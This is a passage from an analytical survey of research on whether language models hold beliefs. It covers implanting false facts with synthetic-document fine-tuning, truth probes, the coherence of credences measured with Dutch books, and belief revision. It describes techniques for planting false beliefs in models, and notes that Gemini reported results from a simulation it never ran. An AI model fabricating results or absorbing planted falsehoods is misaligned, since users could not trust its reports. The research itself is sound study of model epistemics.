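The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact in Llama 3.3 70B. For the first, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best. The second was AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as "350°F" with "450°F" as the ideal temperature for cakes. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

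To test whether the model used the cake fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules about temperature in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The budget question requires several steps of reasoning, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models generally worked from the false fact, though much less so in practical tasks when that fact was egregious. The effects could reach surprisingly distant topics, as when a model trained on inverse cube gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit usually changed one aspect of a fact but not its consequences.

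The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as before but was much worse at applying it. So a model can learn to state a claim without learning to use it, and direct questions won't reveal the difference.

### Whether the implanted facts survive scrutiny

Fine-tuned models held on to implanted facts more firmly than prompted ones when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then gave up the implanted fact much more often than before, while the fine-tuned model changed only slightly. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions the false fact caused. The fine-tuned models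 mostly kept to their claim and often tried to persuade their opponent, whereas the prompted ones often conceded.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and encouraged it to question its own knowledge. It changed its position on an implanted fact while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript about cakes, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

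These tests partly answer the worry about acceptance. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on simple questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The fine-tuned models passed both tests, so they don't seem to have been pretending. However, the tests varied the instructions and pressure but not the practical stakes, which Friedman and Duede think matter most.

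The researchers had less success implanting the false inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. The fine-tuned model used this law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could correctly identify the law as false. The model seems to have retained both the false claim and the true one, with the form of the question determining which it used.

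A fact was easier to implant if the original model already assigned a higher probability to the false answer. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the differences between facts on most measures. This is modest evidence that a model's stored claims support one another, since a new claim is harder to implant when it conflicts with many old ones.

But a belief can be deep in this sense without being rational. The debate test counts it as a success when the model keeps a false belief despite sound arguments against it, whereas someone with an epistemic commitment ought to give the belief up. The way the models acquired their beliefs is also worrying. In one version of the experiment, each document opened with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice had little or no effect except when the facts were egregious. The model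 could easily recognise such a document as false when asked, but it still absorbed the content in training. It also made no difference whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none. A person who came to believe something from a page marked "false" would not be entitled to the belief.

The findings apply to more than one model. In tests of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models took on the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, also took them on very readily. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these and might be better at detecting that something is wrong.

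### What probes show about implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. For most of these facts, the probe classified the false claim as true and the original claim as false. It did so for the fine-tuned models and also for the prompted ones, which had easily dropped their claims under pressure. The result supports Friedman and Duede, because the probe gave much the same reading for a claim that the model would keep asserting under pressure and for one that it asserted only because of the prompt.

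The researchers then tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 true facts they had not implanted, and searched for any single direction that separated the false from the true. They repeatedly trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The implanted true facts were a control, since a probe that only detected recent training would have classified them as false too.

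This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted by fine-tuning, it missed all of the claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish the missed claims from real knowledge. The models may still have believed the claims that the probe detected, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied on this difference. But the probe also responded to signs of hypothetical scenarios, which fits better with the model treating some of the claims as suppositions.

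### One model for any false fact

Fine-tuning on documents requires a new training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the field before each document. They then tested it on facts left out of training.

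The researchers defined the belief rate as the share of replies that act on a fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning before it. They excluded replies that mention the prompt because a model that writes "according to the facts provided, Apple was founded in 1995" is reporting what its prompt contains, much as Anna reports what a sign says. One reply that counted as belief came from a model whose prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this, took the year to be 2023, and answered 28.

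On simple questions about unseen facts, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. The increase is still large in the paper's appendix, which gives lower figures for replies that never cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The main figures may therefore include some replies that did cite it.

The result for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, depended heavily on the definition of belief. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the false fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of replies. Counting only its actions would have suggested that it believed nearly everything in the field, when it was mostly following the prompt and citing it.

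The small model's beliefs were also shallower than those from ordinary document fine-tuning. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure of a claim, then said that authoritative references contradicted it. The model trained to use the field kept its claim less often than models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on documents about one fact each, especially when the claim was egregious or about events after the training data ended.

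But training on a single fact also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent "Ondari River". Ordinary learning doesn't have this side effect. Someone who learns the wrong temperature for baking cakes doesn't start to believe in imaginary rivers. So even a deeply implanted belief may differ from one a model acquired in the usual way, and the three measures of belief depth would not detect this difference. The model trained to use the field kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

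Finally, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose again, and on some tests it matched the rate from training on a single fact. However, they warn that this result is hard to trust because the reward was almost the same as the measure. The model may have learned to stop mentioning where the fact came from without believing it any more than before.

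They therefore also examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations are pushing the model towards, including words it never writes. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The original model's activations pointed to such words much more when its prompt contained a false fact. After training, a false fact in the field produced no more of them than a true one, both before and after the reward was introduced. This is useful evidence because the reward depended only on what the model wrote. But finding no detectable sign of disbelief is weaker than showing belief, because a model that had stopped assessing the contents of the field, and simply used them, could give the same reading.

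## Coherent degrees of belief

The tests with implanted facts sorted replies by whether the model acted on a claim. But belief also comes in degrees, which matter when someone has to decide, for example, whether to move a wedding indoors because it might rain. If a language model has degrees of belief, or credences, researchers first have to find out what they are, but can then check whether they are coherent without knowing which of the claims are true.

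### How to find a model's credence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three methods of estimating a model's credence in a claim, such as the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is in the claim and take a reply of "75%" to mean a credence of 0.75. They can ask who directed the film a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, and count the replies that name Fincher. Or they can ask whether the claim is true or false and measure the probability of the token "True".

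Hofweber and colleagues developed a version of the token method that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the probability that "yes" comes next after "Is it the case that p?" This number is too low to be the credence, because the model might agree in other words, such as "indeed", or avoid the question. So they add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, as(p), and of all those that disagree, ds(p), and define the credence as

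cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If agreeing replies have a total probability of 0.6, disagreeing replies 0.2 and evasive ones 0.2, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition does not require a model's credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, because a believer can have incoherent credences, and if the definition ruled them out, there would be no point in testing whether a model's credences are coherent.

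All three methods can go wrong. A stated percentage is one of several that the model might have produced, and it may imitate how people talk about confidence. The share of replies naming Fincher depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much likelier tokens dominate. Suppose only two replies are possible, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the likelier reply appears 90% of the time, and at a temperature of 2, it appears 63% of the time. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the typical value in training, but they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of replies match a credence.

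Token probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, and "yes" can be likely for reasons other than belief. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their method fails for a model that lies. At turn 12 of the traffic-light conversation, the method might well have assigned DeepSeek V4 Pro a high credence in weight sensors even if the model still believed in metal detection.

The methods often disagree about the same model. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that did badly on ten-option questions stated a confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label such as "entailment" applied to a text, and separately whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1. With token probabilities, the sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average and was usually too low. With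 stated probabilities, it differed by 0.122 and tended to be too high. For "entailment", the token method gave 0.11 to the label and 0.42 to its negation.

A poor measurement can also make a model look coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a Qwen reasoning model stated almost complete confidence in nearly everything. When they asked it the same question 16 times, its confidence in the different answers it gave added up to about 6 on average, though only one answer could be right. Yet the model did well on a test of whether its confidence in a two-step answer equals the product of its confidences in the steps, because numbers close to 1 have a product close to 1.

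Repeated sampling gave more varied numbers and exposed more violations. One test compared questions like "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" with easier ones like "Where was David Fincher born?" In 31% of cases, the model was less confident about the easier question. Matta and colleagues conclude that either the model's credences are incoherent or sampling doesn't measure them. But some of these cases may be coherent. A model that wrongly identifies Quentin Tarantino as the director of *Fight Club*, and can correctly give Tarantino's birthplace, will be confident about the first question and may be unable to answer the second.

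### Dutch books

Hofweber and colleagues use an argument about accuracy to explain why credences should obey the probability axioms. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that a train is late and also 0.7 that it isn't. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model scores 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whether or not the train is late. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate in both cases, scoring 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is. Hofweber and colleagues hold that the argument applies only to systems that aim at truth, which excludes base models.

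Betting gives another reason for credences to be coherent. If a credence of 0.7 makes 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar, the same model would pay $1.40 for two bets of which exactly one will pay out, and it would lose 40 cents whether or not the train was late. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of credences is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

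Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure how incoherent a model's answers are. Their measure, the arbitrage profit, is the most that a trader could be sure of winning by betting at the model's probabilities, per unit staked:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the trader's stake on it, which is negative if the trader sells the bet. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the trader's lowest profit across all outcomes for each set of bets, then selects the set for which that profit is highest. The resulting profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. It also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, so a profit of 0.01 means that the model's probabilities could be made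 coherent by changing each of them by at most 0.01.

In one case, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to either, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a unit of each of the first two bets for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit of the combined bet for 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the trader collects a third on the bet for that range and owes a third on the combined bet. Otherwise, no bet pays out. The trader keeps about 0.011 in every case.

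These three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns. The model seems to have counted how often each event had happened and miscounted by two. If so, its method was coherent, but it made a mistake in the counting.

### What Andrews and Sarkar found

The main experiment covered 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a date. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session, as different users might. They tested 15 models and collected 365,100 forecasts, including all the variations.

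The arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer and more capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied far less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, partly because nobody can forecast a stock's next move very well. Still, the more coherent models were generally more accurate.

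Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B because it had been unusually coherent in early tests. The profit rose when they added questions that linked two stocks or several days, such as whether both stocks would fall. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so they also compared question sets of equal size. The model's answers were again less coherent on sets with tighter logical links.

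Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning" or "My phone battery is at 70%". Most of the notes increased incoherence, and some raised the profit about tenfold. In one of the worst, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. The same note accompanied all 14 questions but affected the answers unevenly. If it had only made the model more optimistic, the answers could have moved together and stayed coherent.

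When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. So the model can produce a coherent set of forecasts when it is given the related questions together. Consistency within and between conversations is a larger question that also involves how a model revises its beliefs.

The method doesn't require anyone to know the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on a single day ten years ahead, and could measure the incoherence immediately. But this also means that the arbitrage profit doesn't show whether a forecast is sensible. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that they measured the coherence of a model's answers, and these may not correspond to what the model believes, if it believes anything.

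### Coherence without taking a stand

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by rarely agreeing to anything. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested small models on logic problems, each with some premises and a possible conclusion φ. They asked whether φ follows from the premises, and separately whether its negation, ¬φ, follows. If p(φ) and p(¬φ) are the probabilities of "yes" to these questions, the commitment score is

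c = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

Consistent premises can't imply both φ and ¬φ, so Mohammad and Hasan count any excess of the commitment score c over 1 as a violation. Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of 0.025, the lowest of the four models in the main test. But its average commitment score was 0.115, and it reached a definite verdict on only 7.4% of the 204 problems. TinyLlama reached a verdict on 79.4%, but its average score was 1.698 and it violated the rule every time. It tended to say yes to everything, and only about a third of its verdicts were right.

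A low score isn't always a sign of evasion, because in 62 of the problems the premises settle nothing and "no" is the right answer to both questions. But Qwen2.5-3B declined to choose in over 90% of problems of every kind. One could also say it took a stand by claiming that nothing followed from the premises, and was usually wrong.

Mohammad and Hasan describe a trade-off between coherence and commitment. Much of this follows from the arithmetic, since a model with a score below 1 can't commit a violation. A better model could avoid the trade-off by scoring 1 whenever the premises settle the matter and 0 when they don't. The measure also suits only questions about what follows from premises. Li and colleagues asked whether a label applied and whether it didn't, so one of the two had to be true. By the token method, Qwen3.8-27B answered no to both in 196 of 480 pairs, and counting only totals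 above 1 would have missed all of these.

### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that making language models larger will never remove their incoherence. Goldstein shows that even when a model's token probabilities reflect a consistent view of the facts, answers chosen from them will be incoherent if the model is uncertain and so spreads its probability over several hypotheses.

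Suppose someone asks a model how likely Ajax is to win a horse race, how likely Bella is, and how likely it is that one of them will. The model divides its probability among three hypotheses, each of which is coherent:

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | Ajax wins | Bella wins | Either wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

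If the model always gives its likeliest answer, it will answer 30% for Ajax and 40% for Bella, following hypothesis 1. But under both hypotheses 2 and 3, the chance that one of the two wins is 30%, and these hypotheses have a combined probability of 0.6, so the model will answer 30% to the last question. With bets that pay $100, it would pay $30 to back Ajax and $40 to back Bella, then sell for $30 a bet that one of them will win. It loses $40 whichever horse wins. Choosing answers at random according to their probabilities is worse, because the model may then give different answers to the same question.

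A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and say 21% for Ajax, 25% for Bella and 46% for either, which is coherent. Goldstein gives a similar argument about choices, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it will pay for each swap as it cycles through them.

But a network could do the averaging internally and then make "21%" by far the most likely answer. Goldstein replies that training on varied text rewards models for spreading their probability over many continuations. That seems right for base models but less convincing for models that have had further training and reason before they answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same forecast all five times for 95% of the questions that Andrews and Sarkar repeated. With the token probabilities in Goldstein's example, all five answers would agree less than 10% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was still slightly incoherent,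 but the cause must usually have been something other than this spread of probability, such as miscounting.

Goldstein also considers whether a model might have coherent credences in its activations even though its answers are incoherent. He doubts that these would be beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a language model produces whatever text its token probabilities favour. This argument seems hasty, because token probabilities are the last step of a long computation. Something much like weighing beliefs and goals could happen earlier in that computation, and Goldstein grants that this is possible in principle.

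### Whether people would pass

Some incoherence must be compatible with belief, because people have beliefs and are incoherent too. When people judge three or more possibilities separately, their probabilities often add up to more than 1. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Jev, a model that its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, while Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities added up to only 0.71. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, also found that models deviate from probability theory in systematic, human-like ways.

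Goldstein accepts this, but thinks that human incoherence has a different explanation. People have beliefs and desires that mostly guide what they do, but particular biases or random noise sometimes interfere. A language model's mistakes need no such explanation, because its token probabilities account for all its outputs. Yet a complete account of someone's neurons might also explain everything they say, and we wouldn't conclude that they have no beliefs. We can attribute beliefs to a system if doing so also explains and predicts its behaviour well, and for some models it does. GPT-OSS-120B's errors look rather like noise around a sensible method, a pattern that Goldstein thinks is compatible with having beliefs.

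Goldstein suggests that being coherent as often as people are might be enough for belief. In earlier results that Andrews reviews in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), newer generations of models departed less from rational choice than older ones, which is mildly encouraging. But Andrews and Sarkar tested no people, so their study can't show which models would meet this standard.

### How much coherence a commitment needs

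Credences can usefully describe a model's answers even if the answers are only approximately coherent. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were on average within 0.002 of a coherent set of credences, so that set describes them almost perfectly. Some of Mistral Small 3.2's answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to become coherent, so no single set of credences describes its answers well.

On Levi's view, a small inconsistency doesn't cancel an epistemic commitment. But the holder has to repair conflicts that come to light. GPT-OSS-120B's coherent answers to all 14 questions at once show that it can make its forecasts fit together, but not that it would correct a forecast it had already given.

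Even coherent credences can lead to incompatible commitments. Suppose two horses in a race, Ajax and Bella, each have a 40% chance of winning. It is more likely than not that Ajax will lose, that Bella will lose, and that one of them will win. A model that asserts whatever it finds more likely than not will assert all three, though they can't all be true. Some philosophers think it is rational to assert one's best guess, but someone who takes on a commitment with each assertion can't keep all three. The model could avoid the conflict by saying instead that each horse has a 40% chance of winning and that there is an 80% chance one of them wins.

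## Revising beliefs when evidence arrives or is withdrawn

Credences can be coherent at every moment and still change for no good reason. Someone could have one coherent set of credences about the horses Ajax and Bella on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, without learning anything new about either. An epistemic commitment should change only when the reasons for it do, so it matters how a system's beliefs relate to its earlier ones.

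### Bayes' rule and predictable changes of mind

Bayes' rule determines how far a credence should move in response to evidence. Suppose you have a credence of 0.7 that a friend still lives in Germany, and you are waiting for a postcard from her. You think the chance of a German postmark is 0.9 if she lives there and 0.2 if she has moved, since she might be visiting. The postcard arrives with a German postmark. If H is the claim that she lives in Germany and E is the postmark, your new credence should be

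P(H | E) = P(E | H)·P(H) / [P(E | H)·P(H) + P(E | not H)·P(not H)]

which is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91. Statisticians call the old credence the prior and the new one the posterior. A foreign postmark would have lowered your credence to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.23.

Before the postcard came, you should have given a German postmark a probability of 0.69 and a foreign one 0.31. If you weight the two possible posteriors by these probabilities, the average is 0.7, your starting probability. People often express this property, called the martingale property, by saying that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of mind. Strictly, the property concerns the average change. Here a rise was more likely than a fall, but a fall would have been larger. If you expected the postcard to make you more confident on average, you should already have been more confident.

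### Two older standards

Bayes' rule applies to degrees of belief. The AGM theory of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, applies to claims that an agent simply believes or doesn't. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations on K, the set of everything the agent believes, including all logical consequences. Expansion, K + α, adds the claim α and whatever follows from it. Contraction, K − α, removes α along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K * α, adds α while keeping the whole set consistent. Isaac Levi proposed that revision amounts to removing the denial of α and then adding α:

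K * α = (K − ¬α) + α

Suppose someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. They infer that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learn that it is in Brazil. They must give up at least one of their three original beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM requires the agent to change as little as possible and to give up less entrenched beliefs first, but it gives little guidance on which beliefs are less entrenched.

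AGM also requires the agent to accept any new claim it uses to revise its beliefs. In the traffic-light conversation, it would specify how DeepSeek V4 Pro should fit the claim about weight sensors in with its other beliefs, but not whether it should believe the user.

An AGM belief set contains claims but no record of why the agent believes them. In 1979, Jon Doyle had already built such a record into his truth maintenance system, which stores which beliefs support which and re-evaluates them when a support is withdrawn. Suppose Anna believes that the last train leaves at 11:40 because she read it in the timetable and a clerk told her so. If she learns that the timetable is out of date, she can keep the belief because she still has the clerk's word. But if the clerk read the time off the same timetable, she has lost both reasons and should give the belief up. A truth maintenance system can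 distinguish these cases because it has recorded where the clerk's information came from. A language model has no such record unless engineers add one.

### One conversation or several

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether models' credences were coherent enough for updating to make sense before testing how well the models updated. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B about future events. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, ten whether a broader event gets at least as high a probability as a narrower one it includes, and ten whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. Any violation would allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss.

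When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, nearly every model broke nearly every rule in more than half the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbas on a certain date and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. When the researchers asked related questions one after another in the same conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios.

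Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability, but that separate conversations lack a "persistent common representation". On this reading, the models have no single credence about the 2028 election that they use in every conversation. They produce a number separately in each conversation, then make their later answers in that conversation fit it.

The results support the second half of this reading better than the first. The researchers counted violations of any size, and the models' answers involved some randomness, so a model with one stable credence and slightly noisy answers would also have failed often. Gemini's 50% and 55% could easily be noisy readings of a single credence just under 50%. Noise is a less plausible explanation for its answers about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan before September 2026, where it gave 35% to a blockade and 88% to no blockade.

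Separate conversations agreed with each other more in Smolin and Wilder's experiments and in GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts than on the election questions. But the prompts in those studies contained the evidence, so conversations could agree by reasoning from the same facts, while the election questions came with no evidence. A model may well reach verdicts in the same way across conversations without having a stored verdict that they all draw on.

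Consistency within a conversation is some evidence of commitment, because the model treats a number it has already given as limiting what it can say next. But the evidence is weak, because a model that has already given a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the election can get the 50% chance for anyone else by subtraction, without having an opinion about the election.

### Updating on experimental results

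In the main experiments, Filbry and colleagues compared models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In one task, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify which of eight invented proteins it had been given from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior probabilities and the exact formulas for how likely each result was for each protein, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior. The other task was a game of twenty questions about animals. It has no single correct posterior, so the researchers asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal and used those estimates to calculate what its credences should be.

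They measured the gap between the correct probabilities p and the model's probabilities q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) · log(p(θ) / q(θ))

The sum runs over all hypotheses θ. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match, and it becomes very large when a model assigns almost no probability to a hypothesis that the evidence leaves open.

A small version of the protein task had four proteins, all equally likely at the start, and one measurement. The result was about 29 times as likely for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. The correct posterior was therefore 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357, a divergence of about 0.32, as if the result were less than twice as likely for Xylocorein. With reasoning, the model worked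 through the formula for each protein and got the exact posterior.

The full experiments had similar results. Without reasoning, all five models diverged badly from the correct posterior after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal reasoner did when it also chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but got its probability wrong, and the weaker ones did little better than guessing. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior on the proteins, however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. Reasoning also helped all three in the game of twenty questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten questions.

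In a harder version of the protein task, the likelihoods have no exact formula and must be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation but couldn't run code, so it described running one and reported invented results, giving 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of zero, though their correct probabilities were 16% and 26%. This is a particularly bad mistake because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and its answers almost matched the ideal reasoner's.

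These results are good evidence that models can follow reasons when a prompt sets them out. A model could have ranked the proteins correctly just by responding to the low measurement, as Gemma did without reasoning, but it couldn't have arrived at 0.967 that way. However, users rarely supply exact likelihoods, and a model can do this calculation as an exercise without believing anything about invented proteins. The reasoning models were less exact in twenty questions, which comes closer to testing a model's own views.

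### Whether reasoning entrenches beliefs

For most real questions, nobody can calculate the correct posterior. The martingale property still provides a test, because predictable changes of mind are a fault whatever the truth is. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason step by step about forecasts, about opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and about whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. They then fitted a line to the changes in credence:

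Δb = β₁·b + β₀ + ε

Here b is the credence before a change, Δb is the change, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational agent. A positive slope means higher credences tend to rise more than lower ones, which the researchers call entrenchment. If the slope is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

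The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference overall, though having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment. Forecasts were less accurate when the score was further from zero, and at a score of about 0.04 they were worse than answering 50% every time.

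A positive slope could mean that models start out cautious and become suitably confident as they reason. For forecasts, the poor accuracy counts against this explanation. But He and colleagues couldn't establish the same link for papers, and the opinions have no agreed answers to check against.

It is also unclear whose credences the study measured. GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and was told to give its own probability as an independent observer. The score may therefore partly measure how persuasive a reader finds one-sided reasoning. Other models and two people gave similar ratings, but they followed the same instructions.

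*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no entrenchment in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find, for example, the best combination of ingredients and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, they chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to belong to the best combination. Options that the models had rated highly tended to fall in later estimates, which is a sign of overreacting to new data. The estimated credences moved about three times as far after the first results as they did later.

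Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. If a judge misreads a credence of 0.5 as 0.6, the next reading will probably be closer to 0.5. The credence will then seem to fall after being high, so even a perfectly rational agent will seem to overreact. In a simulation, the original method gave a rational agent a score of −0.035. A corrected version, which uses an earlier reading so that the errors don't overlap, gave 0.002. The newer models still overreacted by the corrected measure. The flaw probably doesn't explain the positive scores in the 2025 study either, since it lowers scores.

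The two findings may be compatible. The 2025 models had only their own arguments to respond to, while the newer ones received new data in every round. But the studies also used different models and subjects, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Akke and colleagues think that models rely too heavily on whatever data is in their context. The models they tested kept choosing experiments similar to those already listed in the prompt, even when their reasoning expressed an intention to explore. Agents that had a statistical tool explored more once the researchers removed the list. This behavior looks more like reacting to the data in view than weighing it. The Martingale Score couldn't have revealed it, because the score measures how credences move but not why.

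### Withdrawing a reason

A more direct way to test whether a belief rests on a reason is to withdraw the reason. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked a model to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, they withdrew the statement about priority and asked again.

| | Scores | Who has priority | First answer | Answer after the withdrawal | Correct after the withdrawal |
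|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | A 7, B 9, C 5 | B | B | B | 46.7% |
| Answer should change | A 7, B 9, C 5 | A | A | B | 93.1% |

Almost all of the ten models' first answers were correct. A model that keeps track of reasons would do well both when withdrawing evidence should change the answer and when it should not. A model that abandons its answer in response to the word "withdraw" would do well only when the answer should change, and the results were close to this second pattern.

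The models weren't switching at random, however, because a random choice between the other two candidates would be right only half the time. They seem to have compared the scores but left out the candidate who had lost priority. In one case, candidate S had the highest score, 837, and X had 774. Two Gemma 3 models stated the rule correctly but then chose X as the highest scorer, treating S as withdrawn when only S's priority had been withdrawn.

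Asking the models for a short explanation before the answer raised their accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when they should have kept their answer, and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.8%, when they should have changed it. Instructions helped less. Telling five of the models to judge by the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when they should have kept their answer, but general advice to be careful raised it by 7.0 points, so most of the benefit may have come from taking more care.

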